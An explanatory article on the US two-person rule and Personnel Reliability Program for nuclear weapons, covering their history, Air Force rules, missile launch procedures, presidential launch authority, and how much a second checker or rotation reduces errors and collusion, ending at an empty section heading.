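# The two-person rule and personnel reliability programs for nuclear weapons

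## What the controls guard against and how they fit together

The two-person rule and the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) are the main controls that the United States military places on the people who handle its nuclear weapons. The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present for any act on a nuclear weapon or its critical components. Under the PRP, the Defense Department certifies people for nuclear duties, keeps evaluating them while they serve, and removes those it no longer trusts. Fences and armed guards protect against intruders, while these two controls deal with people to whom the military has already given access. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) put the number of people with access to American nuclear weapons at about 120,000. The arsenal has shrunk a great deal since then, but people still have to guard,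 move and maintain every weapon in it.

### Mistakes and unauthorized acts

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) opens with the reason for these controls, which is that nuclear weapons need special consideration, partly because of the political consequences of "an accident or an unauthorized act". The Department of Defense has sometimes grouped the two together. Its published accounts of nuclear accidents defined an accident to include an unauthorized launch that could risk the outbreak of war. The controls are easier to understand if the two are kept separate, because a measure that prevents one may do little to prevent the other.

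Engineers at Sandia Corporation, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, sorted the hazards into four groups in *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a secret report that the government has since partly declassified. The groups were equipment that fails by itself; equipment that fails because of fire, shock or stray current; accidental human actions; and deliberate unauthorized human actions. The engineers thought the equipment hazards were fairly well controlled. They worried more about human behavior, which they called "the least understood major factor bearing on nuclear safety".

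Their examples of accidental actions include a technician hunting for a fault with improvised equipment, connecting the wrong cable, or brushing against a switch on a test set. Their table of past accidents includes a 1957 case in which a crew member in the bomb bay of a B-36 bomber touched an exposed release cable. The bomb fell, and its conventional explosive went off. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, cites a document Schlosser got the government to release, which lists at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents from 1950 through 1968. Thirty-two of those incidents were serious accidents. None of the weapons produced a full-scale nuclear explosion, which Blair finds surprising, though he credits it partly to engineers and handlers.

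The deliberate acts that Sandia's engineers considered included enemy sabotage, psychotic action, and the seizure of American weapons by the allied forces that shared them. They also considered that even a loyal, sane crew might fire its weapons without orders because of faulty local intelligence or because it misjudged a nuclear accident nearby.

The distinction matters because a precaution that prevents accidents may not prevent deliberate acts. A wire and seal over a critical switch will keep someone from bumping it by mistake, but will not stop a person with pliers who wants to throw it. Sandia's engineers listed procedures against human error, including the two-person rule, and noted that these were not necessarily as effective against someone who wanted the weapon to go off.

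Authorized people can cause either kind of harm because, unlike outsiders, they are near the weapon and know how it works. William Stevens, who finished the 1961 report, thought the military had been careless with that knowledge. The National Security Archive (2022), drawing on his later history of the subject, reports that he considered the manuals and training so thorough that they could teach a bad actor to defeat the weapon's protections. The report therefore recommended that the military cut back the technical detail in both, most of which field repair crews no longer needed because they had begun to swap whole components.

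Authorized people also get tired, bored and ill. Abrams, a physician, noted that a missile launch officer could spend up to a year of a four-year tour in an underground control center, and that errors in round-the-clock industries rise between three and five in the morning. He also quoted a 1963 finding that the most dangerous situations in the Navy had involved people who showed no psychiatric disturbance when they were first given sensitive duties. If that is right, screening people only once, before they start, can't be enough. Much of his evidence concerns the armed forces at large, so it shows how such failings arise better than it shows how common they were among nuclear crews. He judged that one serviceman running amok mattered far less than the ordinary loss of efficiency and reliability that comes with psychological disorders.

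### Surety, access, insider and certification

The military calls the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons "nuclear surety." The Department of Defense's 1996 weapon system safety manual, since replaced, defines each part. Safety means protecting the weapons against risks in their surroundings, within the limits of cost, time and military usefulness. Security means protecting them against theft, sabotage, loss of custody and unauthorized access. Use control means the measures that let authorized people use a weapon and prevent or delay use by anyone else.

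Four standards fall under these definitions. There must be measures to keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear yield, to prevent deliberate arming, launch or release without orders, to prevent inadvertent arming, launch or release, and to keep the weapons secure. The department explained that "prevent" means minimizing the possibility of the event and does not imply absolute assurance, so "surety" here refers to a goal.

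The PRP manual defines access more narrowly than everyday speech does, as the opportunity to tamper with or modify a nuclear weapon, a critical component of a weapon system, or the material that controls launch and release. A person does not count as having access while under the escort or observation of PRP-certified people who can detect an unauthorized act. An escorted electrician repairing the lights in a weapons storage building may therefore stand an arm's length from a warhead without having access to it under the program's definition.

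Under the PRP manual, a person lacks access while being watched by someone who is certified and "capable", meaning they know enough to recognize a wrong act when it happens. A visitor whose escort cannot tell a routine test from a dangerous one therefore has access, regardless of the paperwork. The 1996 safety manual had a looser test, under which an escort or a guard for either the person or the weapon was enough. Read literally, the PRP manual's exception also means that two certified technicians working side by side each lack access while the other is watching competently. The department certifies both anyway, which makes sense because each one's presence allows the other to be there.

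An insider is a person with authorized access who could deliberately misuse it or make a harmful mistake.

The 1996 manual uses "certification" broadly to mean a service's finding that a person, procedure, piece of equipment, facility or organization can safely perform its nuclear task. Certifying a person involves training, a test of technical skill, and a judgment of reliability under the PRP. The certifying official, an officer or civilian, decides whether someone is reliable enough for nuclear duty and is accountable for that decision. The Department of the Air Force requires this official to have enough personal contact with subordinates to judge them continually.

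The program sorts its posts into two grades, based on the danger a person could pose and with little regard for rank. People in critical positions generally have both access to the weapons and technical knowledge, can directly or indirectly cause a launch, or handle the codes. People in controlled positions have access without the knowledge, control entry to the weapons, or serve as their armed guards. Technical knowledge here means enough understanding to harm a weapon in a way that could go undetected in normal operations.

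### Four layers

Four layers of control help prevent a detonation that nobody ordered. Locks and codes secure the weapon itself. The best known is the permissive action link, a coded switch that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Guards control who comes near the weapon. The two-person rule governs what people do once they are near it, and crews carry it out through team requirements and marked no-lone zones. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, quotes a 2013 Air Force instruction in which the rule's stated aim is to prevent a lone individual from performing an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", so the rule covers both mistakes and deliberate misuse. The reliability program governs how the military selects these people and continues to evaluate them.

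The other layers depend on screening people well. The guards need a reliability program of their own, and the people who keep the codes for the locks hold critical positions under the PRP. The second person in a two-person team adds protection only if sober, alert and willing to object, which the PRP is supposed to establish. An error in judging people can therefore weaken every other layer at once, while a stolen code or a sleeping guard would not undermine the screening in the same way.

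Layers can also substitute for each other to some extent. When Abrams wrote in 1986, the Navy had no permissive action links on its submarine missiles, and a captain with several officers could have launched without a code from higher authority. The safeguards were the number of crew members who had to agree and their reliability. By contrast, Sandia's engineers had considered weapon systems with a single operator in 1961, and suggested that a coded control might restore the intent of the two-man rule.

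### Who holds the weapons and who writes the rules

The Air Force has the land-based intercontinental missiles, along with the bombs and cruise missiles its aircraft carry. The Navy has the ballistic missiles on submarines. The Army still had nuclear missile units in the 1980s but has no nuclear weapons now. Personnel from some NATO allies have access to American weapons, and the Defense Department expects each of those countries to run its own equivalent of the PRP.

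The Defense Department sets the rules in several documents. *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, presented in its 2017 revision on The President and the Bomb, sets the policy on reliability. Under it, the department's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) gives the mandatory procedures. In mid-2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, from the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name), still listed that manual as current, with its last change dated May 2022. It also listed a 2014 manual on weapon system safety and a classified 2022 manual on nuclear weapon security.

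The services then add supplements. The Air Force's supplement of April 2024 prints the department's manual in full and inserts its own paragraphs where they apply. A service may write procedures for carrying out the PRP but may not add requirements to it. As an exception, the services may set separate reliability rules for the people who guard nuclear weapons, and the Air Force has done so for its security forces with a program called Arming and Use of Force. The Air Force says the two programs have the same essential elements but are administered differently.

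The remaining control is a set of safety rules for each weapon system, which specify what operations crews may perform with the weapon and under what conditions. Sandia's 1961 report describes how these rules were written at the time. A study group, made up as far as practicable of people who had not designed or built the weapon, examined it and the plan for operating it. The group's draft went to the service headquarters, then to the Secretary of Defense, then to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of making the weapons, and back to the Secretary for final approval. If the plan involved flying the weapon in peacetime, the President also had to approve the rules.

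### Where the controls came from

In the first years of the nuclear age, the design of the weapons limited what one person could do quickly. Sandia's engineers recalled that in the late 1940s the military kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb, and a trained crew needed many hours to make a bomb ready. During the 1950s, designers moved to sealed-pit weapons, with the nuclear material permanently inside, and the armed forces began to keep a large part of the stockpile on alert, ready for use within minutes. Both changes improved readiness, but they also gave anyone alone with a weapon access to a complete one.

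How often that happened is hard to establish. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, a blog post, reprints an account by an analyst who had studied the problem at RAND, the Air Force's think tank. He wrote that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that one person, perhaps an airman, might sometimes have had access to a weapon and could have triggered a detonation. He was writing from memory long afterwards, and the last claim fits sealed-pit weapons much better than older ones, in which someone would first have had to insert the nuclear material.

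The analyst was evidently Fred Iklé, whose RAND study of the risk of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation is dated 15 October 1958. According to Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*, Iklé proposed locks on the weapons and more use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of a real attack. These hardware measures do not depend on anyone's good behavior. Sandia published its own first safety report in February 1959, and in June 1960 the Defense Department issued a directive with four standards that it was still using, nearly word for word, in 1996.

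The two-man rule, as people then called it, dates from the same years. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* places its introduction in the late 1950s. The National Security Archive describes the 1961 Sandia report as recommending the rule, but Sandia's engineers listed it among techniques already in effect, describing it as "no single individual allowed access to a weapon". The idea was also built into equipment. The Archive, drawing on Stevens, describes a new cockpit switch for Strategic Air Command bombers, separate from the existing arming control, that required a second crew member to confirm the intent to release a bomb.

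Sandia's 1961 list of techniques against human error includes seals, authentication procedures and strict maintenance rules, but no screening of people. Screening became the job of the reliability program. By 1981 the Defense Department had a formal statement of the program's purpose, which Abrams quotes: to guard the weapons against loss, theft, sabotage, unauthorized use and accidental damage by employing only people of proven loyalty, integrity and discretion. The department reissued its directive in December 1985 and again as *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993). In the current manual, which has the same number as that directive, 5210.42, the department describes screening, background investigation and continuing evaluation together as protection against "insider threats".

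## How the two-person rule works

The U.S. Air Force (2020) sets out its version of the two-person rule in Chapter 5 of Instruction 91-101, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program*, amended in April 2022. That edition was still in force in February 2026, when Spangdahlem Air Base, an American base in Germany, issued local rules under it in *Nuclear Surety Standards* (2026).

The chapter implements a shorter Defense Department rule that covers every American nuclear weapon in war and peace. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) reproduces that rule.

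### The zone and the team

A unit must clearly mark every no-lone zone at the entry points inside the protected area. It may not post signs on the outside, presumably because they would show strangers which buildings and aircraft hold nuclear weapons. The unit admits only escorted visitors and people who qualify for a two-person team to the zone.

A team consists of at least two people whom the commander has authorized and whose qualifications their supervisor has verified. Each of them must meet five requirements:

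- hold certification under the PRP or the security forces' equivalent program;
- know the surety requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly;
- have completed nuclear surety training;
- have been designated to perform that task.

A supervisor can check most of the requirements for a two-person team from a file. But a person's ability to detect a wrong act depends on the job. An expert on missiles, for example, may not notice a mistake in the repair of a bomber's release system.

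Once work begins, the team must follow the rule until it has secured the weapon or been relieved by authorized people. A member who sees a wrong action must take "immediate, positive steps" to prevent or stop it, and must report any deviation to a supervisor at once. The chapter makes no exception for rank, so a junior airman and a sergeant have the same duty to stop each other.

The preface to the original March 2020 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) warned that service members who failed to observe these paragraphs would violate Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes failure to obey orders and regulations. The preface to the amended edition does not include this warning.

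### Violations and permitted deviations

A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, even if there is no evidence that the person touched anything. This standard is sensible because a skilled person might tamper without leaving a trace, and an investigator could not later prove that no tampering had occurred. Anyone who detects a violation must report it.

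The Air Force applies the same burden of proof to equipment. If a unit has stored a critical component improperly, the component loses its certification unless the investigation positively rules out tampering. In Europe, the regional command's additions to *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) route reports of violations through the command post to the wing commander. A two-person team must then find out whether anyone performed an unauthorized act, inspect the components involved, and restore the integrity of the system.

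Some lapses in observation do not violate the rule, because the test is whether anyone had the opportunity to do something wrong. When more than two people are working, one may go out of sight to a place from which it is impossible to affect the weapon, provided the others know where that person is and why. The Air Force gives the example of a lavatory inside the zone. A momentary breach is also allowed if nobody had the chance to do anything wrong, and a team member may disappear briefly when constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. Applying these allowances takes considerable judgment. For example, whether two people at opposite ends of a large aircraft are complying depends on what each of them could reach.

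The Air Force permits deliberate deviations from the two-person rule in three situations. First, the safety rules for a particular weapon system may authorize one. Second, a team may deviate in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, and the unit reports the deviation to its weapons safety office afterward. Exercises of war plans do not count as emergencies. Third, during maintenance on an underground launch center, after a crew has removed all the critical components, one qualified person may watch the entrance alone if two locks secure it and no one knows both combinations.

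### Who may not pair with whom

The rule also restricts which qualified people may work together. Two people who both hold interim certification, a provisional status short of full approval under the PRP, may not form a team. A pilot with interim certification also may not fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, because there is no second person in the cockpit to compensate for the pilot's provisional status.

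The people who control entry to a no-lone zone must also follow the two-person rule, and they may not form a team with anyone inside. Otherwise, a short-staffed unit could count the guard at the door as the partner of a technician inside, even though a guard checking badges cannot monitor the technician's work.

A visitor who does not qualify may enter only to perform a specific task, and only with two qualified escorts. One escort would not be enough, because the visitor is not qualified to watch the escort, who would in effect be alone with the weapon.

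The Air Force bars from these teams anyone to whom the Energy Department has granted "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) has since extended the ban to all the services. The Air Force also excludes people who carry an assignment code connected with its studies of unauthorized launch. These specialists are presumably among the most trusted in the field. But the rule depends on each member being able to recognize what the other is doing wrong, and an ordinary technician might not recognize sabotage by someone who had studied how to defeat the weapon's protections. Separating that knowledge from physical access is a narrower version of the remedy William Stevens and his colleagues at Sandia proposed in 1961, which was to reduce the technical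 detail in everyone's manuals.

Allied personnel may join a two-person team at bases in Europe if their country runs an equivalent reliability program. When only an allied pilot is vouching for who may enter the area around an aircraft, an American custodian must stay there until someone with authority releases the weapon.

### Seals and split knowledge

Two people cannot watch every switch at every hour, so the Air Force also uses seals. The simpler kind is a wire fastened to a switch, cover or handle and closed with a soft seal, which a crew crimps to leave a distinctive mark. Others are self-locking and carry a serial number. The National Security Agency develops special tamper indicators for the interior of some critical components. A seal can show that someone has been there but cannot stop a determined person, so it is useful only if someone inspects it and nobody can replace it unnoticed.

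The U.S. Air Force's earlier instruction, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), barred the people who stored and accounted for seals from installing them, and allowed only two-person teams to install and check them. The European command still keeps custody and installation apart. Its rules also treat a broken seal differently depending on whether a two-person team saw it break, even if the damage is identical. A team that sees a seal break simply replaces it. If someone finds a seal already broken, a team guards the item, investigators look for the cause, and crews check the weapon before anyone reseals it.

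Split knowledge applies the same principle to secrets. One approved way to store critical components without a team watching them is a vault with two combinations, where each person knows only one. The Air Force goes further with launch codes. Its missile safety rules bar both individuals and the teams that carry and install the codes from holding any set of codes and coding devices that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon, so two people who conspired would still lack part of the information.

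The Air Force takes a similar precaution before it tests its launch equipment with live missiles disconnected. A two-person team makes a final inspection of the silo, and neither member may have been on the team that prepared the silo for the test.

### From "cannot" to "minimize and detect"

In 2013 the Air Force said the rule was meant to ensure that someone working alone "cannot perform" a wrong act on a weapon, whether by mistake or on purpose. Under the amended 2020 text, the rule is designed to "minimize and detect opportunities" for someone alone to commit such an act.

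The 2013 wording was never quite accurate, because that instruction contained the same allowances for emergencies and for a colleague briefly out of sight. The newer phrase matches the Defense Department's long-standing explanation that "prevent" does not imply absolute assurance. It also adds detection as a separate aim, which fits the chapter's emphasis on seals and reporting.

The Air Force now claims less for the two-person rule, but overall it asks slightly more of the people who follow it. In 2013 it wrote that escorts "should" be capable of detecting wrong acts, and it now requires them to be. It has also added the commander's authorization and the supervisor's verification to the team requirements, and it explicitly requires all personnel to report violations they detect. The only real loosening is the deviation for launch center maintenance, which was not in the 2013 list.

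### Launching a land-based missile

The Minuteman III, the Air Force's intercontinental missile, sits in an unstaffed silo. Two-officer crews control it from underground launch centers some distance away. The launch procedure extends the two-person rule by requiring agreement between the two officers in one center and then between two centers.

Both officers must authenticate an execution order before either acts on it. They then enable the missile. In Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article by the Air Force's public affairs staff, a senior code controller compares this step to cocking a pistol. To launch, the crew must turn a key and three other switches at the same time.

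The design makes it physically impractical for one person to launch a missile alone. On the older Minuteman II, the two keys were 12 feet apart, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* gives the same distance for Delta One, a preserved launch center. The newer console works faster, but one person still cannot launch a missile from it, according to the caption to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III*.

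A successful key turn sends only a "launch vote". Two different votes enable a launch, according to the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* (2016), so a second crew in another center normally has to turn its keys too. At least two centers must be able to monitor each silo and inhibit a launch from it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must begin to inhibit it immediately.

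The safety rules set a minimum of 30 minutes on a "one-vote timer" to give the other centers time to recognize and inhibit a single launch command. The timer would serve no purpose if one vote did nothing, which suggests that a lone vote could eventually take effect if nobody canceled it. The code controller's assurance that "one crew can't launch by themselves" therefore seems to depend on other crews noticing and objecting. That is weaker protection than requiring their active consent, though half an hour is a long time for several crews to miss an alarm.

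The need for a second center has other exceptions. If only one center can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, its crew normally cannot launch them, because the Air Force leaves only the inhibit code in the launch panel. Both officers must stay awake. At advanced stages of readiness, the Air Force can restore the center's ability to launch, but it then staffs the center with two full crews, and both crews must authenticate the order. An aircraft can also launch the missiles by radio if the underground crews cannot, though the centers must block its access until emergency procedures allow it.

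In normal conditions, one of the two officers on duty may sleep, provided that the door is secure, the authentication materials are locked away, and nobody else is in the center. The wing commander and a few other senior officers can visit without waking the sleeping officer, but only if they are certified, come alone, and have had no contact with the unlock codes or the studies of unauthorized launch. Crews have not always followed these rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* relays an Associated Press report of two cases in 2013, at Minot and Malmstrom air force bases, in which officers deliberately left the blast door open while one of them slept. The Air Force punished both members of each crew administratively.

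This arrangement also protects against a crew that refuses to launch. The requirement for a second person was never meant to let anyone veto a valid order. Wiese reports that if one center tries to inhibit an authorized launch, several others together can override it. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) includes "degradation of weapon effectiveness" among the things that surety should prevent.

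### The President's decision

Officers in the launch center authenticate an order to confirm that it is genuine. They are not told the reasons for it, and the procedure does not require them to judge it. The Defense Department's 2024 surety policy describes the President as "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". The President may consult military officers and advisers beforehand but does not need anyone else's agreement. The President also does not go through the PRP.

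Major Harold Hering ran into this limit in 1973. Hering, an Air Force officer and Vietnam veteran, was training as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The procedures he was learning checked everyone below the President, so he asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and held that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that as a human being he felt he did need to know. He lost his appeal and had to leave the service.

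The Air Force's position is easier to understand given that the PRP, as Wiese explains it, screens out both people who might launch without orders and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. If every crew judged the President's state of mind for itself, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would ever be launched, and a crew with only a coded message would have little basis for that judgment anyway. But this only shows that the check does not belong in a launch center. Hering had asked whether there was a check anywhere, and the board did not answer him.

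Less than a year later, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger apparently had similar worries. In the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency, he reportedly told senior commanders to consult him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal power to do this, and the arrangement ended with the crisis.

Proposals for a formal second vote have mostly concerned first use, meaning a nuclear strike before an enemy has launched one. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2016 that would have required Congress to declare war before the President could order such a strike. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University suggested in 2018 that the Secretary of Defense should certify that an order was valid and the Attorney General should certify that it was legal.

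The two-person rule supports requiring a second person to approve a launch order. The military does not let even a wing commander with decades of good service work alone on a warhead, because anyone can fall ill, drink, panic or be deceived. It is hard to see why the same reasoning should not apply to the person who can order a launch, whose error would do the most damage.

Opponents answer that speed matters far more when the decision is the President's. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the President would have only part of that time to decide. If a second official had to agree, an enemy could block retaliation by killing or cutting off either one. The missile force avoids this problem by having many crews, any two of which are enough, but spreading the President's authority that way would be difficult without increasing the number of people who could start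 a war. Opponents also object that an appointed official should not overrule an elected commander in chief, and that official's consent may be a weak check if the President can dismiss them.

The objection about speed is strong when an attack is under way, but weak when the United States is considering a first strike, which usually allows hours or days for consultation. The remaining worry is that allies who rely on American protection would find that promise less credible if someone could veto a first strike. That is a real drawback, but it seems smaller than the danger of leaving a deliberate first strike to one person's judgment.

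A warning of attack that might be false is a much harder case. In 1979 and 1980, American computers falsely indicated Soviet attacks. A President who ordered a launch because of a false warning would believe it was retaliation, but the United States would be using nuclear weapons first. A second opinion would be most valuable in this situation, but there would also be the least time to get one.

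## How much a second person adds

Every arrangement described so far relies on a second person to stop what the first gets wrong. How often that works depends partly on how careful each person is, but more on whether they tend to fail at the same time.

Suppose a technician overlooks a misconnected cable once in every 100 jobs, and a partner who checks the work is equally likely to overlook it. If the two checks are independent, meaning the partner's chance of missing the cable is the same whether or not the technician missed it, both will miss it once in 10,000 jobs. The two chances can be multiplied this way only if the checks are independent.

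Two people doing the same job rarely miss errors independently. A technician misses more errors when the label is smudged, the manual is ambiguous or the shift is in its tenth hour, and the partner has the same label, manual and shift. In the extreme case, every miss comes from one misprint in a checklist that both people read, so the partner catches none of them and two people do no better than one. This can happen even if neither influences the other.

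### The dependence formulas

Engineers usually estimate how much protection is lost when two people's errors are not independent with a method from civilian nuclear power. Swain and Guttmann (1980) described it in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, written at Sandia for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They considered one worker checking another and thought full independence would be "most unusual." They also thought complete dependence, where the checker always repeats the worker's mistake, was unlikely, so they defined three levels in between.

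The final edition came out in 1983, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out its formulas. A check that would fail with probability p on its own fails with a higher probability if the check before it has already failed:

| Dependence | Chance that the next check also fails | The same, with p = 0.01 | Both of two checks fail, per 10,000 jobs | All of four checks fail, per million jobs |
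|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 | 6 | 2 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 | 15 | 35 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | 50 | 1,300 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Each formula is a weighted average of two cases, one in which the second check fails because the first one did and one in which it fails at its own rate, p. The first case has a weight of one-half under high dependence, one-seventh under moderate dependence, and one-twentieth under low dependence.

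One person working alone would miss 100 errors in 10,000 jobs. An independent partner would cut that to one, a moderately dependent partner to about 15, and a highly dependent partner to about 50. Four independent checks, the number the Air Force missed at Minot in 2007, would all fail once in 100 million jobs. Four highly dependent checks would all fail about 13 times in 10,000 jobs, only slightly less often than two moderately dependent ones.

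Under these formulas, when dependence is high, replacing the second person with someone ten times as careful reduces double failures by less than 1 percent. Keeping the same person but lowering dependence from high to low reduces them from about 50 to about 6.

Even the high-dependence figure for four checks may be optimistic. Swain and Guttmann assumed that each check depends only on the one immediately before it, which they acknowledged was not entirely valid. A fourth person who sees three signatures on a form has less reason to check carefully than someone who sees one.

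Analysts are supposed to choose a level of dependence by looking at how close two tasks are in space, time and function, and how alike the people are in status, training and responsibility. If in doubt, they should pick the higher level. Almost all of these factors point to dependence in a two-person team at a warhead, where two airmen with the same training work through one checklist at the same moment, a few feet apart. It therefore seems sensible to assume moderate or high dependence for their honest mistakes. The Air Force gets closer to independence when it separates people, for example by sending a fresh team to inspect a silo before a launch test.

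Dependence can also make a second error less likely. Someone who has just made a mistake may take extra care over the next step, and rivals may enjoy catching each other's mistakes. Swain and Guttmann left this out because people in power plants mostly cooperate. Weapons crews presumably cooperate too.

### How good the weights are

Yang and Park point out that Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for the weights and recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

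Yang and Park made a first attempt at measuring the dependence weights, using errors that students made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they calculated how much more often a student failed the later action after failing the earlier one. The weights ranged from 20 to 100 percent, all above the 14 percent that the handbook assigns to moderate dependence.

These figures are less alarming than they look, because each rests on one or two double failures among 12 to 16 trials, and every pair listed has at least one, which pushes the estimates up. They also come from students following on from their own mistakes, which is different from a partner checking someone else's work. The more useful result may be that dependence fell when the two actions took place in different parts of the control display, which fits the handbook's advice about distance.

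The power industry has started to move away from fixed weights. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, describe a method that EPRI, the industry's research institute, finished in 2025. The analyst has to write down a believable way that one cause could defeat a whole group of actions, then estimate the chance of that cause. A change of crew or a success between two actions is a reason to treat them as separate.

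EPRI also sets a minimum for the combined chance of failure, because multiplying probabilities can otherwise produce absurdly small numbers. Even if no other shared cause seems to matter, the analyst must allow for a crew that has fixed on the wrong goal, with a probability of 5 in 10,000 when it has less than an hour to recover. This number is for reactor operators in an emergency and can't be applied to warhead handling. Still, it makes one in 100 million for any four people seem implausible, and Swain and Guttmann had also told analysts to distrust very low joint probabilities.

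### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals offer better field evidence, because many require two nurses to verify the patient and the drug before giving certain high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference was large enough to matter to patients.

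Taken at face value, those rates mean that the second nurse let through about 71 percent of the errors that would have happened without a check. On the handbook's scale, this falls between high and complete dependence. Dependence may not explain all of it, since a checker can be worse at noticing a wrong dose than the first nurse is at avoiding one, even if the two never speak. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a second person.

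*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a gain of about the same size, a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. It also summarizes the main systematic review, by Koyama and colleagues (2020). That review found insufficient evidence that double-checking is associated with fewer errors than single-checking, and most of the studies it compared did not define an independent check or examine whether nurses performed one. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as evidence that double-checking is ineffective as nurses actually do it. That goes too far, because the studies can't show what a proper check would achieve if nobody recorded whether the second nurse looked at the drug before hearing the first nurse's answer.

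Practice on hospital wards suggests that proper checks are uncommon. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes checks ranging from independent verification to "primed" checks, in which the second nurse confirms what the first has already worked out. A completed form therefore doesn't establish that anyone checked independently. The obstacles are interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, no available second nurse, and a feeling that the check is unnecessary.

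Simulations let researchers watch double-checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a double-check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the patient. A catch rate of zero is suspicious, and the count may leave out errors that a nurse caught and corrected. But in 14 of the 29 cases, nurses checked the incorrect step and still did not notice the error. In the other 15, the check seems to have skipped that step.

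In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff entered a room with planted errors and hazards. They dealt correctly with a median of six of the eight, but performed a median of one of the seven items in the joint double-check. Being able to spot errors evidently did not make them carry out the double-check.

Weapons work differs from hospital work in ways that should help. The second technician is there for the whole task, instead of being called away from another patient. Both technicians have to know the task, and the Air Force can discipline either of them for a lapse. But the work is repetitive and almost always goes right, so the partner learns to expect a correct result. Much of the checking also consists of reading steps aloud, which heavily primes the partner. The hospital figures probably understate what a well-run weapons team catches, but they are still a better starting point than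 squaring the error rate.

### Stopping a deliberate act

Deliberate misuse needs a different calculation from error, because conditions that cause mistakes, such as a smudged label, don't make anyone a saboteur. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 people in a force of 10,000 would misuse a weapon if they had the chance. If everyone works alone, one job in 1,000 leaves such a person alone with a weapon. If a scheduler pairs people at random, only about one pair in a million consists of two such people. Random pairing therefore makes it about a thousand times less likely that a weapon is left only with people who would misuse it.

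All of this depends on who chooses the pairs. If the ten can pick their own partners and find one another, they make up five of the 5,000 pairs, which is one in 1,000 again, so the second person adds nothing. The Air Force requires someone to designate each team member for the task, which helps, but its five requirements for team members don't stop the same two friends from working together for years.

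Rotation works mainly by preventing people from planning around a known partner. If the scheduler reshuffled everyone daily, two of the ten would land on the same team once or twice a year by chance. But neither would know about the other, and finding out would mean making a proposal to a stranger who would very probably report it.

An insider recruiting a partner is a more realistic danger than two saboteurs being paired by chance. About one random pair in 500 includes one of the ten saboteurs. If each saboteur could talk one partner in twenty into helping, the chance of a compromised pair would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. Low dependence uses the same arithmetic, with the second person going along with the first one time in twenty. An insider with a fixed partner also has months to find out about that person's debts, grudges and politics before saying anything risky.

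A third person makes collusion harder. Bunn (2004) reports in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-man rule. About three random teams of three in every 1,000 would include one of the ten. If each of the other two would agree one time in twenty, the chance that all three would cooperate falls to about one in 133,000. The real chance is probably higher, since the third person has to refuse two colleagues instead of one.

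Coercion makes a partner's agreement unnecessary. An insider can overpower the partner, or an outsider can threaten the partner's family. The second person then helps only by raising an alarm in time, and the protection comes from the guards who respond. An insider can also deceive a partner. A senior technician who announces that the procedure has changed may get a junior one to help without either of them thinking of it as a conspiracy. It is therefore important that each member can recognize a wrong act, whatever the other says about it.

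A second person catches mistakes best by checking the work later, alone, and without knowing the first person's answer, but to guard against sabotage they must be present while the work is done. The two-person rule keeps both people together, so it should protect better against a lone saboteur than against a misunderstanding they share.

### Experiments on joint dishonesty

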